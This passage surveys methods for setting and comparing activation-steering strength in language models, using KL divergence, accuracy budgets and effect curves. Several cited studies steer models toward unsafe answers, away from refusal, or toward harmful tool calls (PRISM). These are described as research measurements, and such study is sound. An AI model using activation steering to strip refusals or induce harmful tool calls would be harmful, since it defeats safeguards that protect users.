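KL strength counts every change in the distribution, so it doesn't show whether the shift went in the expected direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a more specific output test to choose features. They amplify a feature during a single run on a neutral prompt and look at the rank and probability of the tokens that represent it. For a feature about apples, they check whether "apple" and similar tokens became likely. Features that pass are more likely to steer well. One could combine the two measures by setting all candidate features to the same KL and then comparing how much each one raises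 the probability of the right tokens.

### KL as a guide to the coefficient

Researchers also use KL to choose the coefficient while the model is generating text. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) introduced this idea in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*. They steered Mistral 7B toward another language, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal style, and found that no single coefficient worked for every target. A coefficient of 1 was enough for Italian, French and Spanish, but Chinese and unsafe answers needed a higher one.

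The right strength also changed during an answer. When they steered only the first token toward Italian, the model began its answer about deserts with "Due", Italian for "two", and then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". When they steered every token with a coefficient of 4, the answer stayed in Italian but made no sense. They suspected that this was because they kept steering after it was no longer necessary, since an answer that has begun in Italian tends to continue in Italian anyway.

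Their method therefore computes two distributions before each token, one clean and one with strong steering at a coefficient of 2. It keeps only tokens that are among the most likely in at least one of the two, which gives the truncated distributions $\tilde p$ and $\tilde p_{\alpha=2}$, and sets the coefficient for that token to

$$\alpha_i = \min\big(\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \tilde p_{\alpha=2}),\; 2\big)$$

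The coefficient is 1.2 if strong steering would shift the distribution by 1.2 nats, and 2 if it would shift it by 5 nats. Once the answer is well under way in Italian, strong steering would change almost nothing, so the KL is perhaps 0.02 and the method applies almost no steering.

When Scalena and colleagues steered language together with unsafe or informal style, this method gave the best balance of accuracy and fluency in most cases, even though they had picked the best coefficient for each competing schedule. The coefficient generally dropped sharply after the first few tokens. However, they tested only one model. The formula is also a rule of thumb that uses a number of nats directly as a coefficient, and there is no theoretical reason why 1.2 nats should correspond to a coefficient of 1.2. The KL is also higher when fewer tokens remain after truncation.

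The rule caps the coefficient and places no limit on the KL of the final output. A true KL ceiling appears in Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*. They build steering vectors from an agent's past attempts at similar tasks, by contrasting successful behaviour with failures, and then choose the strength by

$$\alpha^* = \max\big\{\alpha \in \mathcal{A} : \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\alpha) \le \epsilon\big\}$$

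where $\mathcal{A}$ is a short list of candidate coefficients, $P$ is the clean distribution, $P_\alpha$ is the steered one and $\epsilon$ is the ceiling. Suppose the candidates 1, 2, 4 and 8 cause 0.02, 0.08, 0.3 and 1.1 nats, and the ceiling is 0.5. The rule picks 4.

Zhao and colleagues call the ceiling a simplified version of the 2024 method, but the two rules respond to a large KL in opposite ways. If strong steering would shift the output by 5 nats, the 2024 rule applies the full coefficient of 2, because the text evidently hasn't taken on the property yet. The ceiling instead lowers the coefficient, because a shift that large might do damage.

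The agents did better with the new vectors. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 39.6% of tasks without memory, 47.0% with CAA and 56.7% with the new method. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, CAA cut the average reward from 46.3 to 20.7, while the new method raised it slightly, to 48.2. These comparisons can't establish that the ceiling prevented the kind of damage that CAA did on WebShop, because the new method also builds a separate vector for each task, whereas CAA used one fixed vector for the whole dataset.

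The ceiling adds some time, since the model has to try out the candidates. This took 130 milliseconds, more than any other step before the model began to write. Retrieval, vector construction, calibration and reading the prompt took about 293 milliseconds in total, almost exactly the same as for a competing method that gives the agent written instructions to read.

Setting a ceiling on the KL is a looser control than matching the KL. Two vectors under the same ceiling of 0.5 nats may shift the output by 0.3 and 0.48 nats, particularly if there are few candidate coefficients. If the KL dips as the coefficient grows, the rule may pick a coefficient larger than one that exceeded the ceiling. This is probably harmless for everyday steering, but a researcher who wants to rank the two vectors should report the KL that each one reached.

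More seriously, a KL ceiling on the steered text also limits the change that the researcher wants. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 95% of the time and with "Sure" 5% of the time, and the researcher wants to reverse these odds. The reversal gives a clean-first KL of 2.65 nats. Under a ceiling of 0.5 nats, steering would have to stop at roughly even odds, however precise the vector was. A low KL on prompts where the behaviour should change may mean that the intervention failed.

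### KL as a report of side effects

An earlier paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), avoided this problem by measuring KL on other text. Li, Patel and colleagues made LLaMA-7B more truthful by shifting the outputs of 48 attention heads, the parallel units of a layer's attention part. Their coefficient is in units of standard deviations of the activations along each head's direction. To "calibrate the strength of the intervention", they reported the KL between the next-token distributions before and after the edit on a sample of Open Web Text, a collection of ordinary web pages. They don't specify which distribution comes first in the KL.

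They also compared several directions, each with its best coefficient. The score in the last column combines how truthful and informative the answers were. The unmodified model scored 30.5%.

| Direction | Coefficient | KL on web text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 0.02 | 31.2% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without truth labels | 5 | 0.06 | 33.4% |
| Weights of a truthfulness classifier | 15 | 0.06 | 34.8% |
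| Difference between the means of true and false answers | 20 | 0.27 | 42.3% |

The random direction and the difference of means have the same coefficient, but the difference of means changed the output more than thirteen times as much. The random direction was a much weaker control than the coefficients suggest. This doesn't overturn the result, because Li and colleagues searched for the best coefficient for each direction, so larger coefficients within their search range presumably did no better for the random direction. The two directions in the middle had the same KL of 0.06, although the coefficient for the classifier's direction was three times as large as the other's. The classifier's direction scored 1.4 points higher.

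KL was even more useful when they varied where to intervene. Choosing individual activation coordinates across all attention heads, with a coefficient of 15, made 55.3% of answers truthful, compared with 45.1% for choosing whole heads with a coefficient of 20. Despite the smaller coefficient, intervening on individual coordinates shifted the output much more, with a KL of 1.95, about seven times as high as for whole heads. Its combined score was also lower (39.2% against 42.3%) because the answers had become less informative.

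Li and colleagues also compared steering with other methods, which is where a common unit should be most useful. In a test with few training examples, their steering method reached a combined score of 43.5% with a KL of 0.40. Prompting the model with worked examples scored higher, at 49.5%, but they gave no KL for it, although one could measure it by placing the same examples before the web text. Fine-tuning scored 36.1% with a KL of only 0.01. Training on the truthful answers alone had made the KL rise drastically, so they alternated it with further training on Open Web Text, the same collection on which they measured the KL. The low KL therefore shows that the fine-tuned model stayed close to the original on that kind of text, but the model may have moved much further on other kinds.

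## Measuring the disturbance on unrelated text

Li and colleagues chose their coefficients first and then reported the KL on web text. A researcher can instead start by limiting how much an intervention may change the output on text unrelated to the target behaviour, then raise each method's coefficient until the KL on that text reaches the limit. The best method is the one that produces the most target behaviour at that limit.

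The budget has to apply to unrelated text because a KL on the steered prompts includes the change that the researcher wants. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) does measure KL on the steered prompt $x$, where it looks for the steering $u$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_u(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

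Here $R$ is a reward for the response $y$, $\pi_u$ is the steered model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the clean one, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The KL has the steered model as its first argument and is summed over the tokens of the response. This is a sensible objective for finding one intervention, because many changes can give the same reward and the penalty favours the smallest of them.

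KL on the refusal prompts is less useful for ranking methods by how much they disturb the model. Suppose method A fully reverses the odds of "Sorry" and "Sure" from the earlier example and does nothing else, while method B only makes the odds even but also puts French words into recipes. On the refusal prompts, A has the higher KL and so looks more disruptive. On neutral text, A's KL is close to zero, and B's is higher because of the French words.

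### A family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker used an off-target budget to test whether the direction that best detects a concept in the activations is also the best for steering. A direction $w$ used for detection is called a probe, and its score for an activation $h$ is $w^\top h$. They judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

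Two natural candidates are the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, which is the CAA vector, and the Fisher discriminant, which also accounts for how much activations vary within each group. Suppose activations have two coordinates that vary independently within each group, with variance 4 on the first and 0.25 on the second. True answers are on average 2 higher than false ones on the first coordinate and 1 higher on the second, so the mean difference is $(2, 1)$. The discriminant divides each difference by its variance, which gives $(0.5, 4)$. It weights the second coordinate eight times as heavily as the first because the groups overlap less there, even though their means are closer.

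Sadeghi and Becker connect the two with a family of directions, each scaled to length one:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The matrix $\Sigma_W$ contains the variances and covariances within the groups, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ controls how much the variation counts. In the example, $\lambda = 0$ gives the discriminant, a very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, and a $\lambda$ equal to the average variance $\tau$ gives roughly $(0.33, 0.42)$. They tried 13 values from $0.001\tau$ to $1000\tau$, plus the mean difference itself. (Because they had fewer examples than dimensions, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the family therefore approaches the part of $\Delta\mu$ along which the examples within each group don't vary, which is a different direction from the discriminant.)

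They steered by adding $a\|h\|w$ to the activation $h$, so $a$ is the size of the added vector as a fraction of the activation's norm. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log probability of the true answer minus that of the most probable false answer. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after a review's opening and the words "Overall, the experience was".

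### How they set the budget

The disturbance $K$ is the clean-first KL for the next token after a sentence, averaged over 200 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker set the budget to the $K$ that the mean difference causes at 10% of the norm in LLaMA and Qwen, and at 1% in Gemma. The budgets for truthfulness were 0.0013 nats in LLaMA and 0.0020 in both Qwen and Gemma. For sentiment, they were 0.0016 in LLaMA, 0.0024 in Qwen and 0.0028 in Gemma.

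Gemma needed a smaller push because 10% of the norm caused about a hundred times as much KL. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to the norm of its activations, which is about 40,000, compared with about 10 in LLaMA and 40 in Qwen. But the push is already a share of the norm, so a large norm alone can't explain the difference. Comparing the models at equal relative length would have meant disturbing Gemma far more than the other two.

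These budgets are very small. In a two-token vocabulary, 0.002 nats is a move from 50/50 to roughly 53/47. The best direction in Li and colleagues' study caused a disturbance of 0.27 nats on web text, and *SteerCheck* (2026) matches directions at 0.09 to 0.11 nats on neutral prompts over 16 tokens. But a small budget on neutral text can allow a large effect elsewhere. The 44-point rise in LLaMA's abstentions on uncertain errors occurred with a budget of only 0.0012 nats.

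To compare directions at the budget, they ran each one at six strengths and interpolated between the two results on either side of the budget. For small pushes, $K$ grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolated in $\sqrt{K}$, which is roughly proportional to the strength. Suppose $K$ is 0.0005 and 0.0045 nats at two neighbouring strengths, and the effects there are 0.2 and 0.4. The square root of 0.0020 is halfway between the square roots of those two values, so the estimated effect at a budget of 0.0020 nats is 0.3. This takes less compute than a binary search for every direction, but most of the effects they compare are interpolated, not measured directly.

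### The best probe and the best steering direction

In all three models and for both concepts, probes worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. The strongest steering directions had $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, much closer to the mean difference.

The gap was largest for truthfulness, where the direction at $\tau$ had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect at the same off-target KL. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than both. Sadeghi and Becker chose this direction on one half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, where its effect was 27 to 56% larger than the mean difference's.

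A sweep over ten layers per model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best directions for steering were closer to the mean difference than the best directions for probing were. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer truthfulness at all. The criterion allows the best ranges for steering and probing to overlap, and they did in four of the 59 cases. The ranges were fully separate in the other 55, which is still strong evidence, although neighbouring layers of one model are hardly independent tests.

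The advantage of the intermediate direction for sentiment is less certain. In the main experiment, the probe read up to 120 words of a review, whereas the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompt for both, the gain fell from 31% to 3% in LLaMA, from 56% to 31% in Qwen, and from 27% to zero in Gemma. Probing and steering still worked best with different directions in every case. The large gain therefore seems to come mostly from estimating the directions on text that differed from the steering prompt.

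The choice of KL over length also affected the ranking. Suppose that only the part of the push along $\Delta\mu$ changes the behaviour. Then the effect $S$ of a direction, relative to that of the mean difference, should be

$$\frac{S(\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda,\Delta\mu)$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_{\Delta\mu}$ are the strengths at which the two directions reach the budget. Directions near the probe end have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They also disturb neutral text less, so the budget allows them a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, which is not enough to make up for the poor alignment.

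For truthfulness in Qwen, the formula predicts that the direction at $100\tau$ has 1.11 times the effect of the mean difference, and the measured ratio was 1.12. With pushes of equal length, the predicted ratio would be a cosine, which cannot exceed 1. The direction's small lead therefore comes from its longer push and would probably disappear at equal length. The ranking at equal KL is still the better one for someone who cares about side effects, since the longer push does no more damage to neutral text. For sentiment, the measured gains were larger than predicted (1.51 against 1.19 in Qwen), so the rest of the direction must also contribute.

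### Other budgets

Sadeghi and Becker reread their saved curves at a quarter, half, twice and four times the budget. The best steering direction stayed at $3\tau$ or beyond in every combination, and was the mean difference itself only once, for truthfulness in Qwen at four times the budget. These readings have no confidence intervals. The sixteenfold range of budgets corresponds to only about a fourfold range in the length of the push, and the largest budget is only about 0.011 nats. The ranking may be different at the strengths people use to change long answers.

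The budget also differs across layers. Sadeghi and Becker set it separately at each layer from the mean difference, and for truthfulness in LLaMA it rose from 0.0004 nats at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. Directions at the same layer can be compared fairly, but effects at different layers come with different amounts of disturbance.

Dividing the disturbance by the effect gives a ratio that doesn't require choosing a budget but still depends on the strength of the intervention. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses such a ratio, a score for KL per unit of effect. If doubling a weak push doubles the effect and quadruples the KL, the ratio doubles too, so a method looks better when the researcher applies it more gently. Plotting the whole curve of behaviour against lost capability avoids this problem, and a fixed budget corresponds to one point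 on such a curve.

### Equal KL with unequal disruption

Sadeghi and Becker warn that equal $K$ "need not imply equal disruption of task-specific behavior", and their results include an example. Steering toward "unknown" also made the models abstain on questions they had previously answered correctly. LLaMA had the lowest off-target KL of the three models but lost 7.5% of these answers, compared with 3.0% for Qwen and 0.8% for Gemma.

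The mismatch can also favour one direction over another within a model. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker replaced addition with a rotation controlled by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the angle when the activation already points toward the target. In Qwen, the gate for the intermediate truthfulness direction at $10\tau$ averaged 0.04 on neutral sentences and 0.16 on the task. For the mean difference, it averaged 0.89 on neutral sentences and 0.67 on the task. Matching the KL on neutral text therefore allowed the intermediate direction a much larger intervention on the task. With the gated rotation, intermediate directions beat the mean difference on truthfulness by 40% in Qwen and 73% in LLaMA, although they had shown no clear advantage with addition. Sadeghi and Becker rightly advise against taking these gains at face value.

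In the extreme case, a gate that never opens on Wikipedia sentences has an off-target KL of zero at any strength, so the budget doesn't limit it. Leaving unrelated text alone is desirable in a product, but the researcher then needs another way to choose the steering strength.

Sadeghi and Becker ran into this problem when they steered only the questions that a probe had flagged. The off-target KL would have reflected how often the probe flagged neutral sentences, so they didn't match on it. Among other comparisons, they set ungated steering to lose the same number of correct answers as gated steering. Gated steering then converted more of the uncertain errors into abstentions in all three models, by 29 percentage points against 25 in LLaMA, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma. The comparison is easy to interpret, but in Qwen each method lost only four correct answers out of 472.

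### Budgets in terms of the task

The tolerance can be stated in units that a user cares about, such as a limit on lost answers. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to models that can call tools, for example to search records or process job applications. They estimate a direction associated with harmful tool calls and test whether adding it makes such calls more frequent and subtracting it makes them rarer.

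Their intervention is $h \leftarrow h + a\sigma d$, where $d$ has length one and $\sigma$ is a typical spread of the activations along a reference direction. To compute $\sigma$, they project activations onto that direction, take the median distance from the median, and multiply it by 1.4826, which gives the standard deviation if the projections follow a bell curve. In Qwen3.5-9B, $\sigma$ is 2.75, so a strength of $a = 8$ moves the activations by about 22 units. They use the same $\sigma$ for every direction in a model, so equal values of $a$ move the activations by equal distances.

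They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction. A strength was admissible only if accuracy on legitimate tasks that require a tool fell by at most five percentage points and none of four failure rates rose by more than five points: malformed output, truncated output, calls that the program can't parse, and text with heavy repetition or unprintable characters. From the admissible strengths, they chose the smallest whose result was within one standard error of the best.

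The three smaller models ended up at very different strengths when Bonás and colleagues pushed them toward harmful calls:

| Model | Strength $a$ | Length of push | Harmful calls, change in points | Tool-use accuracy, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 | 22.0 | +76.5 | −2.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 | 2.4 | +6.3 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 14.2 | +19.7 | −1.2 |

The accuracy figures come from 914 tasks that Bonás and colleagues had not used to choose the strengths, so the limit held up well on new tasks. But a five-point limit doesn't produce a matched comparison. Qwen's accuracy fell by more than half the permitted amount and Ministral's didn't fall, and Qwen's strength was the highest they tried. They also applied the limit to only 86 tasks, where five points means a net loss of at most four answers, so one more failure could have ruled out a strength.

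Choosing a strength separately for each direction widened the gap between two directions in Llama-3.1-70B. A direction carried over from the 8B model raised harmful calls by 27.5 points at a strength of 4, while one estimated in the 70B model itself raised them by 76.8 points at a strength of 8. At a strength of 4, the second direction raised them by 45.8 points, so about 31 points of the 49-point gap came from the higher strength. Neither direction lowered tool-use accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The full gap is relevant to someone who wants the largest effect with acceptable side effects. The 18-point gap at equal strength is more relevant to someone studying which direction better captures the behaviour.

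An accuracy budget can also reveal damage that a comparison at equal length misses. Bonás and colleagues pushed Qwen3.5-9B along three random directions by the same length as along the learned one. The random pushes produced one harmful call in 2,400 responses, but they also reduced tool-use accuracy by 11 to 19 points, so all three would have exceeded the five-point limit. This weakens them as controls, since a model that can no longer use tools properly will also make fewer harmful calls.

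### What KL and accuracy each miss

Accuracy changes only when a right answer becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes right. Suppose a model chooses the more probable of two answers, and an intervention lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.99 to 0.55. Accuracy doesn't change, but the clean-first KL is 0.54 nats. If that probability instead falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the model's answer becomes wrong, but the KL is only 0.0008 nats, less than any of the six budgets that Sadeghi and Becker used for truthfulness and sentiment.

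Gains and losses also cancel in an average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the push toward harmful calls made 28 correct tool-use answers wrong and 17 wrong ones right. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, although the result changed on 4.9% of the tasks. Changes can't cancel in KL because it is never negative. But KL also counts harmless changes that an accuracy test ignores, such as a preference for "big" over "large".

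KL on general text gives little information about abilities that such text doesn't require, and an accuracy test gives little information about abilities outside its tasks. For example, Bonás and colleagues steered in five languages but tested legitimate tool use only in English. KL can also help find side effects in the steered text if the researcher separates the intended change from the rest. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) does something similar by reporting the KL for concepts that steering should leave unchanged, but it treats this KL as a result and doesn't hold it constant.

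The results in *PRISM* also suggest a side effect that both budgets could miss. Bonás and colleagues estimated a direction from any tool call, harmful or not, and its cosine with the direction for harmful calls was at least 0.99 in all three smaller models. In Qwen3.5-9B, using this general direction raised harmful calls by 72.5 points, nearly as much as using the harmful-call direction. The intervention may therefore make the model call tools too readily in general. A model with this fault loses little on tasks that require a tool and has little occasion to call one on Wikipedia sentences. To detect the fault, the budget would have to include ordinary requests that the model should answer without a tool.

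## Comparing whole curves instead of one strength

A budget, whether measured in nats or in lost answers, corresponds to one point on each method's trade-off curve. Two methods rank the same at every budget if one curve lies above the other everywhere. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget, so comparing the methods at any single budget is unfair to one of them.

Suppose methods A and B both make a model more cheerful. We plot the share of cheerful answers $E$ against the off-target KL $K$, and both curves have the form

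$$E(K) = E_{\max}\,\frac{K}{K + K_{50}}$$

where $E_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the method approaches at high KL, and $K_{50}$ is the KL at which it gets halfway there. A has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway at 0.05 nats. B has a ceiling of 90% and gets halfway at 0.25 nats.

| Off-target KL (nats) | Cheerful answers with A | Cheerful answers with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 26% |
| 0.35 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
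| 0.5 | 55% | 60% |
| 2 | 59% | 80% |

A beats B by 14 points at 0.1 nats, but B beats A by about 5 points at 0.5 nats. Two research groups that each tested a different one of these budgets would think their results conflicted, even though both were correct. A is the better choice for someone who can tolerate very little disturbance, but someone who needs 70% cheerful answers has to choose B, because A never reaches that rate.

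### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists face the same problem when they compare drugs, so they distinguish potency from efficacy. A drug is more potent if it takes a smaller dose to produce a given effect. Its efficacy is the largest effect it can produce at any dose. In the example, A is more potent, but B has greater efficacy.

The ratio of two effects at one strength can't identify both properties, because it gives one equation for two unknowns. At 0.5 nats, B has 1.1 times the effect of A. Suppose a third method, C, has a ceiling of 66% and gets halfway there at 0.05 nats, like A. At 0.5 nats, C also produces 60% cheerful answers, so its ratio to A is 1.1 as well. But C is exactly as potent as A and has a slightly larger effect at every strength, while B needs five times as much KL as A to get halfway to a much higher ceiling.

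Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found this problem in a ratio that researchers use. They usually choose a steering coefficient on chat prompts and then apply it to an agent, a model that works through a task over several turns with tools. To summarise how well the steering carries over, they divide its effect in the agent by its effect in chat at the same coefficient. A model counts as an amplifier if the ratio is above 1 and an attenuator if it is below 1.

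Pinto steered six models toward or away from refusal at several strengths in both settings and fitted an S-shaped curve to each set of results. The midpoint of the curve, the coefficient at which the effect is halfway to its ceiling, measures potency. These are the five cases in which Pinto examined the ratio:

| Model and direction | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Range of the ratio across strengths |
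|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, toward refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, toward refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, toward refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B, away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.59 to 3.88 |

Every one of them is an amplifier at one strength and an attenuator at another. At a coefficient of 9, Llama's ratio was 1.00, and at a coefficient of 53, the ratio for Qwen2.5-7B toward refusal was 1.04. These look like the same result. Yet Llama needed a higher coefficient in the agent than in chat, and Qwen needed a much lower one. (Llama's shift is small, and in a stricter version of the analysis its confidence interval includes zero.)

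Midpoints still depend on each model's units. From chat to agent, the midpoint fell by 886 in Gemma-3-12B (from about 2,320 to 1,434) and by only 12.4 in Qwen, but in both models the agent midpoint was about 62% of the chat midpoint.

The fitted ceilings in chat and in the agent differed by at most 0.013, so the two settings seem to differ mostly in potency. Pinto doesn't conclude that efficacy is equal, because when steering removes refusals, the ceiling is the point at which no refusals are left, and it doesn't show how many there were to remove. Pinto uses "coherent efficacy" in a different sense, for whether the text is still coherent at a given strength.

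A fitted curve can mislead too. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B toward refusal in the agent setting, the effect rose to 0.995 at a coefficient of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 because the text had collapsed. The fitted midpoint was 37, in the range where the text was collapsing, which produced the largest rise in the study, 20.4. Using the points where the measured effects first crossed one half instead gave a fall of 3.6. Pinto excluded the case, but a reader who saw only the fitted midpoints would not have noticed the problem.

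### The shape that theory predicts

There is some theory behind the S shape. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, a concept is a set of tokens $C$, and steering changes the average probability of its tokens after prompt $j$ by

$$\Delta p(C \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{2|C|}\left(\tanh\!\left(\frac{\nu_j(\alpha) + r_j}{2}\right) - r'_j\right)$$

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S shape. It appears here because the total probability of the concept is a logistic function of its log-odds $x$ against all other tokens, and $\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{x}{2}\right)$. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 50% to 88%, but raising them from 2 to 4 adds only 10 percentage points. The constants $r_j$ and $r'_j$ depend on the prompt and the concept. The function $\nu_j$ stretches the strength axis differently for each prompt,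 so the same coefficient can fall on the steep part of one prompt's curve and the flat part of another's.

The proof requires that every token belongs to exactly one concept, and that its probability depends only on whether the prompt is about that concept. The model in the proof has no layers after the point of steering. It multiplies the steered vector by a matrix to get the logits, without the normalisation that real transformers apply. Real concepts share words and real prompts mix concepts, so the formula gives a reason to expect an S shape but can't predict a real model's curve in detail.

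For real transformers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the output approaches the same distribution for every prompt as the coefficient grows, so the error on ordinary text levels off.

They estimated how often a concept appeared by sampling 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions came from strengths where the text degenerated and the most probable token was a dash or a full stop.

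Their results also suggest that near the start of a trade-off curve, where the push is weak, the effect grows roughly in proportion to $\alpha$ while the error grows with $\alpha^2$, so the effect grows with the square root of the cost. (The simple formula for A and B leaves this out.) A comparison at a very small budget, like those of Sadeghi and Becker, therefore mostly measures how steeply each curve starts. That is useful for gentle steering, but it is weak evidence of which method can reach the larger maximum effect.

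### Success and coherence against edit distance

To put several quite different interventions on the same horizontal axis, Bhalla and colleagues measured the push as a share of the activation's length, which they call the normalised edit distance. Besides SAEs, classifier directions and steering vectors, they tested the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. Each of its features is a single token, and the researcher steers by raising that token's score and converting the result back into an activation. They also tested the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for the layer, and, on Gemma 2 2B, ReFT-r1, a direction trained jointly to detect a concept and steer toward it.

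The experiments steered four models toward ten topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts. An intervention succeeded if the topic appeared in the model's 30-token response. Llama 3.1 8B rated coherence, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.94 with human ratings, depending on which model wrote the text.

The two lens methods generally had the highest success rate at any edit distance, except against ReFT-r1 on Gemma. SAEs, classifier directions and steering vectors needed much larger edits. The SAE curve doesn't start at an edit distance of zero, because an SAE's imperfect reconstruction changes the activation before anyone edits a feature.

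Sample outputs about yoga from Gemma show how misleading it could be to compare methods at a single edit distance. The logit lens worked well at a distance of 0.6, but at 0.7 it made the model repeat the word "Yoga". Steering along a classifier's direction at 0.7 produced a sensible sentence about sitting in a yoga studio. Steering vectors also worked well at 0.6, and their example of excessive steering is at 1.3. These are single examples that Bhalla and colleagues picked as illustrations, but they suggest that the gap between an edit distance that works and one that ruins the output is much wider for some methods than for others.

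Text that just repeats the word "Yoga" thirty times also counts as a success. When the push was too strong, only the lens methods repeated words related to yoga, while the others repeated unrelated phrases such as "in the midst of the forest". Some of the lens methods' lead at large distances may therefore come from broken text that contains the right word.

A second plot avoids this by showing coherence against success. Both axes describe the text, so the methods don't need a common unit of strength. The logit lens and the tuned lens reached success rates of about 50% and 60% with coherence still near normal, and the other methods had clearly worse curves. The plot can also include prompting, which has no edit distance. Bhalla and colleagues asked the model to talk about the topic, and the resulting single point was better than all the curves. On harder targets (religious language, gendered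 language and French), prompting generally did best again, and no other method did consistently well.

### Giving each method its best strength

A benchmark usually has to reduce each curve to one number. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this by scoring each method at its own best strength. For each of 500 concepts, they took ten everyday instructions and generated answers at 14 steering factors. They multiplied each factor by the concept's highest activation in a set of evaluation texts to get the steering coefficient, which makes factors roughly comparable across concepts with different activation scales. They chose the best factor on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. This keeps lucky answers on the first five from raising a method's final score, although five instructions are few for choosing among 14 factors.

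A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The harmonic mean of 2, 1 and 1 is 1.2, a little below their ordinary average of 1.33. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 have the same ordinary average, but their harmonic mean is zero, so a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question gets a zero.

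Prompting averaged 0.89 across two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, compared with 0.74 for the best fine-tuning method, 0.54 for ReFT-r1, 0.24 for the difference of means and 0.17 for SAE features. Prompting scored only slightly higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 10 of the 2B model (0.70 to 0.63), but the gap was much larger at layer 31 of the 9B model (1.07 to 0.40).

The harmonic mean fixes how much lost fluency an increase in the concept can justify. A user who disagrees with that tradeoff can use the curves behind the scores instead. As the steering factor rose, every steering method followed instructions less well. The concept score rose throughout in the later layers, but in the earlier layers it rose and then fell. At any level of instruction-following, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score of all the steering methods. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on the chosen strength, which a comparison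 at only one strength couldn't have shown.

Giving each method its best strength doesn't ensure that it steers in a good direction. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested SAE features selected and labelled with supervision on the same benchmark. These features scored close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small number of added weights. LoRA had scored 0.62 in the original study. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from poor labels. Bhalla and colleagues suspected the same problem, since a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to be about beans.

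### The frontier between behaviour and capability

A researcher can measure benefit and harm separately, rather than combining them in one score, and find the largest effect at each level of harm. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) does this for CAA on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The effect is the rise in the probability of whichever of two answers shows the behaviour, or the fall when steering away from it. The harm is the accuracy lost on the benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science knowledge) and HellaSwag (common sense).

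Raj first chose a layer by looking at the behaviour alone, and then a coefficient by

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\Big\{G(\alpha) : \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon\Big\}$$

where $G$ is the effect, $L_k$ is the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Using the lower end of the interval makes the rule cautious. Suppose steering turns 75 of 1,500 right answers wrong and 75 wrong ones right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the uncertainty alone puts the lower end below −1 point, so the strictest budget rejects the coefficient.

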